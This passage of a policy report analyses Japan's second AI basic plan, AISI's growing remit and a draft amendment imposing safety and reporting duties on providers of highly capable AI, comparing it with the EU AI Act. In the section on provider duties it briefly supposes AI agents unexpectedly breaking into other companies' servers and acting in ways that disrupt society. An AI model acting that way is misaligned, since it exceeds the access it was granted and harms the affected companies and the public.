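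The working group on industrial structure provided the argument for this choice. One member noted that the performance of general-purpose models depends heavily on computing power and data, and doubted that Japan could win a direct contest with countries that are years ahead and have vastly larger budgets. But Japan's factories, hospitals and building sites hold knowledge that is not on the internet, and the country urgently needs labour. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 put the fall in the working-age population outside Tokyo at about 15 million over 30 years. They also cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save work equivalent to about 12 million workers. This is an estimate of potential, not a forecast of how many jobs the plan will replace.

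The strategy is open to doubt. One working group member assumed that models would not keep improving as fast as in recent years, so specialised systems would still need much careful tailoring. But the plan describes frontier technology as "accelerating at an ever-faster pace". If that continues, general-purpose models could take over some of the specialised work, and Japan's advantage would depend more on who controls the data.

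The data may also be hard to obtain. Members of the working group on data complained that Japan had debated the subject for years without changing much. Workers have to organise records that often benefit other people. In the second plan, the government therefore wants organisations to start with the data they have, without first organising all of it. This makes it easier to start, but gives companies no new reason to share their data.

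#### AI sovereignty

The first plan already called for Japan to be more autonomous in AI. The second adopts the term "AI sovereignty", which had also appeared two months earlier in the governing Liberal Democratic Party's white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (自由民主党, 2026).

For the government, sovereignty means avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company. Japan should be able to choose between several models, keep critical services running if a supplier cuts it off, and make parts of the supply chain that other countries need. It does not have to build everything itself, and the government even wants to use the most capable frontier models to find weaknesses in its own computer systems. This aim is more realistic than self-sufficiency, but a choice between several foreign suppliers offers little protection if they are all subject to the same country's export controls.

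#### Cyber risk, AISI and the Act itself

Cybersecurity takes up far more of the second plan than of the first, which mentioned AI-assisted attacks briefly. By July 2026 the government was worried about AI agents that find unknown weaknesses, work out an attack and adjust it without human help. It promised to test critical government systems with frontier AI, warn operators of critical infrastructure and have AISI assess how well new models can hack. These measures are part of a wider cybersecurity package, "Project YATA-Shield".

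AISI's role grows accordingly. In the April paper, the Cabinet Office proposed that AISI create standards for measuring AI, test models itself, collect information on incidents, and cooperate with other countries. It would test new products from companies that had signed cooperation agreements with it and extend its tests from language models to agents and physical AI.

The second plan also has AISI evaluate frontier models that could threaten national security. Working group members had disagreed about how much of this kind of work AISI should do, and one thought it should provide only technical support. They also doubted that it had enough people to reassure the public about AI on top of its other work. The government promises to recruit more technical experts, but the plan drops the goal of doubling the staff and does not report whether AISI reached it.

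The government also committed to reviewing the Act "proactively and continuously" as more capable models appear. The Act already had a review clause, but the plan makes the review a specific task and puts the Cabinet Office in charge of it. The working group that proposed binding duties in November 2026 began work three months after the cabinet adopted this commitment.

### What the plan binds and how to measure it

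A cabinet decision commits the ministers who make it, and they direct the ministries that must carry it out. The plan also lists the ministries responsible for each measure and usually marks one as the leader, which makes clear who should answer for a delay. This puts considerable political pressure on the ministries, but the Act sets no penalty for missing a commitment. Most measures in the plan are worded with verbs such as "promote" or "support" and have neither a deadline nor a budget. The plan cannot change a statute, so a ministry that needs new legal powers must still get them from the Diet.

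The plan imposes no duties on companies directly, and it adds no sanction to their duty to cooperate under Article 7. The government has more influence through the plan's subsidies, tax incentives and public procurement. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor on the expert panel, suggested linking the voluntary Article 13 guideline to procurement, which could give suppliers that want government contracts a commercial reason to follow it. The Digital Agency, the ministry responsible for government IT, promised to consider procurement issues as it revised its own buying rules.

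Some measures do become binding law. In the first plan, the government promised an early bill to make it easier to use personal data for AI development. By July 2026 the Diet had passed it as Act No. 56 of 2026. Once the provisions take effect, organisations may pass on personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. The law also sets penalties for breaking these conditions. The privacy regulator had proposed the exemption in March 2025, before the AI Promotion Act existed, so the plan deserves only part of the credit.

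Under both plans, the Headquarters is to follow progress and to set and monitor "appropriate benchmarks", which neither plan lists. In December 2025, Fukuoka suggested comparing Japan with Britain, Germany, France and South Korea, since comparing it with the United States or China would be unrealistic. Yoshihiro Kawahara, another engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, wanted a permanent organisation inside the government to monitor AI policy and act as a think tank. Murakami opposed creating new bodies while specialists were scarce. The second plan strengthens the secretariat and creates a team in the Cabinet Secretariat to coordinate reforms, which is closer to her position than to Kawahara's.

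The second plan also did not set the investment targets that Takaichi had requested. In a footnote, the government cites projections from a joint meeting of two economic councils in June 2026, but they look too far ahead to show whether this year's measures are working. The English translation is awkward, but the figures appear to be public and private investment of ¥23.1 trillion in vertical AI, ¥10.5 trillion in physical AI and ¥68 trillion in semiconductors by fiscal 2040.

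The results available in July 2026 were mixed. The government acknowledged that the gaps between Japan and other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. This is little evidence of how well the plans work, since the cabinet adopted the first one only in the last days of that year, but later reviews can use it as a baseline.

In December 2025 Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 officials be given access to GENAI, the government's generative AI service, from May 2026, according to a Digital Agency presentation. The second plan gives a figure of 180,000, the largest deployment in Japan's public sector. The government now wants to add AI agents, extend the service to regional offices and release the software as open source so that local governments can use it.

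The government has therefore gone well beyond its original goal for access. The 180,000 probably includes everyone who can open the service, even those who have never tried it. Data on regular use, time saved and errors would show whether GENAI improves officials' work, and the government can collect this data more easily from its own staff than from private companies.

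## The present law compared with the EU AI Act and the draft amendment

The AI Promotion Act mainly organises the government's own work on AI, while the EU AI Act regulates what companies sell and use. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group outlined an amendment that would add binding duties to the Japanese law, but only for providers of the most capable AI. By early December the government had not submitted a bill, so the last column of the table describes a proposal.

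| Question | AI Promotion Act | EU AI Act | Japan's draft amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote AI research and use | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation | Prevent severe harm from highly capable AI |
| Who has duties | Public bodies, researchers, businesses and citizens | Mainly companies that provide AI and organisations that use it | Providers of high-capability AI services |
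| What triggers a duty | For businesses, mainly a public measure that needs their cooperation | The purpose of a system or the capability of a model | Capability and a certain level of use in Japan |
| Before release | No safety requirements | Checks for high-risk systems; testing of the most capable models | Safety measures, with the timing undecided |
| Incident reporting | No duty to report | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems or the most capable models | Serious incidents, plus answers to government demands |
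| Enforcing body | None; the government gives guidance | National authorities and the European Commission | The national government, with a larger role for AISI |
| Sanctions | None | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Penalties for defying orders or reporting duties |
| Foreign firms | Officials expect the Act to apply, but it has no explicit clause | Applies if they supply the EU market or people use their system's output there | Applies if people in Japan use the service to a certain extent |

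### How the EU AI Act works

The Future of Privacy Forum describes the EU law as primarily a product safety regulation. A company must meet its requirements before selling certain AI systems, much as a toy maker must before selling toys. The requirements depend mainly on what people will use the system for:

- Prohibited practices include social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with medical and safety exceptions, emotion recognition at work or school.
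- High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. The provider must manage risks, check the training data, document the system, make human oversight possible and assess whether the system meets the law's requirements.
- Transparency duties apply to chatbots and synthetic media. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose it.
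- Most other systems, such as spam filters, have few or no specific duties under the law.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although providers of some open-source models have lighter duties.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation if it is capable enough. Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

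The EU AI Act sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect information. For large companies, the higher figure applies. A provider of general-purpose models with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

The EU is phasing in these rules. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, while the Commission's power to fine model providers began in August 2026. Most high-risk duties were also originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A company with a high-risk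 system should therefore check whether a postponement applies to it. The proposal matters less for the comparison with Japan's draft amendment, because the amendment resembles the rules for general-purpose models.

### How the draft amendment took shape

The cabinet had committed in July 2026 to reviewing the Act. The seven-member working group conducting the review is chaired by George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. Three of its members had studied the regulation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, well before the Act passed. In *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a paper for a Liberal Democratic Party project team, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024) asked whether such models needed legal regulation and pointed to developments in Europe, the United States and China.

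At the group's first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation was no longer enough. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the minutes, one view was that the government should not use the Act for problems that privacy and industry laws could deal with, but members also raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. They also asked what to do about open-weight models whose developers nobody can identify.

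On 11 November the secretariat presented a grid that divided AI by capability and risks by type. The secretariat saw a strong need for hard law in only one of the four squares, where high-capability AI creates certain risks. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with the rest. It also wanted to prioritize regulating companies that provide AI as a service, because criminal and industry laws already cover much of what users do.

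The proposal had four parts: a duty to keep AI safe, reports to the government, government recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. In the fuller outline of 18 November, the Cabinet Office working group separated reports of serious harm from answers to government demands for information, and gave AISI a larger role.

The outline of a draft bill followed at a meeting on 27 November. According to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News, the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

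### What providers would have to do

The working group chose risks that had become more prominent since the Act passed. These risks include the use of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. The duties would apply to providers whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in such harm. Specialised services with little risk might be exempt.

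A company that builds another firm's AI into its own product would probably not have the same duties as the original provider. The group thought the original provider was better placed to take safety measures and wanted to be cautious about extending the same duties down the supply chain. A shop that uses another firm's chatbot to answer customers would therefore probably keep only its present duty to cooperate.

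Kyodo's account of the Cabinet Office outline gives two examples of safety measures. A provider would have to make its AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It would also have to prevent the AI from unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers, which matters most for AI agents.

If the government found the measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements. It could then order the company to make them, and a company that still refused would face a penalty. The working group called this penalty "indirect" because it would punish a company for defying the authorities, not for having weak safeguards.

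The practical advantage of this approach is that an order can specify what a company must change, whereas a general duty to keep AI safe may leave the company unsure how much testing is enough. The disadvantage is that a careless company can wait for officials to find the problem. The group wanted the government to be able to collect information when serious harm is merely possible, but this would help only if officials learned of the danger in time.

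The 18 November outline is also less clear about penalties than the term "indirect" suggests. In one passage, the group would punish companies that ignore a recommendation or a demand for a report. But the outline's list of provisions for the bill penalises breaches of orders and reporting duties. In Kyodo's later account, an order comes between the recommendation and the penalty, which gives companies another chance to comply. It is unclear whether a company would face a penalty for failing to report an incident that officials had not asked about.

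### What the companies wanted

The Cabinet Office heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary, Google and OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary. It did not publish the submissions from Sakana AI and OpenAI.

Anthropic supported binding rules for the most advanced developers and proposed requiring them by law to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months. It also asked Japan to count companies' reports under the Hiroshima AI Process towards any legal reporting duty. Reusing those reports would save work, but a report written for a voluntary process may not contain everything officials need after an attack.

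Google, which opposed duties that apply before a model's release, asked the government to fit AI incident reports into the existing system for reporting cyber incidents. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, whatever its size, nationality or policy on open weights. A universal standard would stop companies from gaining an advantage by releasing weights, but a small developer would need a larger share of its staff to meet it.

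The Cabinet Office group accommodated much of this. It wanted to align the rules with those of other countries and avoid duplicate reports. It also planned to protect confidential information and cover foreign services that are used enough in Japan, which met SB Intuitions' two main concerns. But it still wanted to be able to intervene before serious harm occurs, while Google wanted companies to report only harm that had already happened.

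### What remains undecided

The government has not decided which models are capable enough to need regulation. At the first meeting, members received a comparison of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations with the 10^26 used in laws such as California's. One objection was that developers will need less computing power over time, so the law should also include a test of what a model can do. A capability test would correspond more closely to the danger a model poses, but companies might not know whether the law applied to them until they had tested their models.

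The government also has to decide how many users in Japan a service must have before the law covers it, whether duties begin during research, development or service, and how much work AISI should do. The working group wrote that foreign services should "naturally" be subject to the rules, but this doesn't give Japan a way to collect a penalty from a company with no assets there. Reporting on the Cabinet Office group after the 11 November meeting, Kyodo also listed the protection of Japanese users of American models as an open question and said the government planned to publish its overall reform plan by the end of the year.

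The size of the penalties remains unconfirmed. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported fines of up to ¥100 million, about $628,000, and up to a year in prison for individuals. The Jiji and Kyodo accounts of the November outline do not give these figures, and the working group's 18 November draft specified neither the type of penalty nor a maximum. The figures are best treated as a press report until the published bill or another primary document confirms them.

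The same caution applies to Faisal's report of on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and a power to name companies that ignore recommendations or orders. An explicit naming power would settle whether the government may name companies, which Article 16 leaves open. Inspections would matter more than the fine in some cases, because officials could check a company's answers themselves.

The reported fine of ¥100 million, if correct, is small compared with the EU's maximum for general-purpose models, which is at least €15 million and rises with turnover. A very large company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to change a profitable service. A prison term could have more effect, but only on people the Japanese authorities can prosecute.

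### One cyberattack under three laws

Suppose criminals use an American company's model to break into a hospital's computers, and the disruption seriously harms several patients. The company used more than 10^25 operations to train the model and has many customers in Japan and the EU.

If the hospital is in Osaka, the present Act does not require the company to test the model before release or to file a report after the attack. The government can ask questions and give advice under Article 16, but the company would face no penalty for ignoring either.

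If the hospital is in Lyon, the company should already have assessed whether the model could help hackers and taken steps to reduce that risk. It must report the serious incident without undue delay. The attack alone does not prove that the company broke the law, because skilled criminals may defeat reasonable safeguards. The Commission can request documents, test the model and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company for neglecting its duties, even if the company fixes the problem immediately.

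Under the draft amendment, the company would also have to take safety measures in Japan if the model met the capability and usage tests. It would have to report the attack to the government, which could demand further information, recommend changes and then order them. The company would be penalised if it defied an order, but not if it complied, even if its original safeguards were poor.

The amendment would therefore help the government most after an incident, when it needs answers from an unwilling company. It would give providers less financial reason to prevent incidents than the EU law does. Concern about reputation and claims for damages may partly make up for the difference.

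### Whether the laws are opposites or copies

Commentators treat the present Japanese law and the EU AI Act as opposites. The Future of Privacy Forum, for example, contrasts Japan's aim of economic growth with the EU's precautionary approach. The EU bans some uses of AI and checks others before sale, while Japan asks businesses to use more AI and cooperate with the authorities.

Unlike the EU AI Act, the AI Promotion Act is a basic law that leaves detailed rules for companies to other statutes. A bank in Tokyo that uses AI to assess loans has no high-risk duties under the Act, but it still has to follow privacy and financial law. Comparing only these two laws therefore exaggerates how free companies are in Japan.

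The Future of Privacy Forum also found common ground on safety, transparency, fairness and accountability, but differences in method. South Korea's law falls between Japan's and the EU's. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI but bans no practices, and its highest fine is only about $21,000. Japan and the EU differ widely on enforcement, but their aims overlap too much to be called opposite.

The claim that the amendment would copy the EU law has some support. Both sets of rules would require providers of very capable models to reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and both would apply to foreign companies. The working group also wants Japan's rules to fit with those abroad, so it has a reason to borrow from the EU.

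The draft amendment resembles the EU AI Act only in its treatment of frontier models. The working group rejected a single law for all AI risks and wrote that regulating AI development and use as such was "not appropriate". Its outline has no list of prohibited practices and no special regime for AI in recruitment, lending or education. The Tokyo bank could keep using its loan software without new duties under the amendment. Even for frontier models, Japan would punish companies only for defying the authorities, while the EU can also punish the original failure to comply.

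California is in some ways a closer comparison because its law, like the Japanese draft, concentrates on a few powerful models instead of covering AI throughout the economy. According to the secretariat's table, California and other American states regulate models trained with at least 10^26 operations and set civil penalties of up to $1 million.

The government is also still trying to remove obstacles to ordinary AI use. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 5 December that the government planned to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules for this purpose. The reforms could therefore make it easier for a hospital or factory to use AI, while the company supplying its most capable model takes on new safety and reporting duties.
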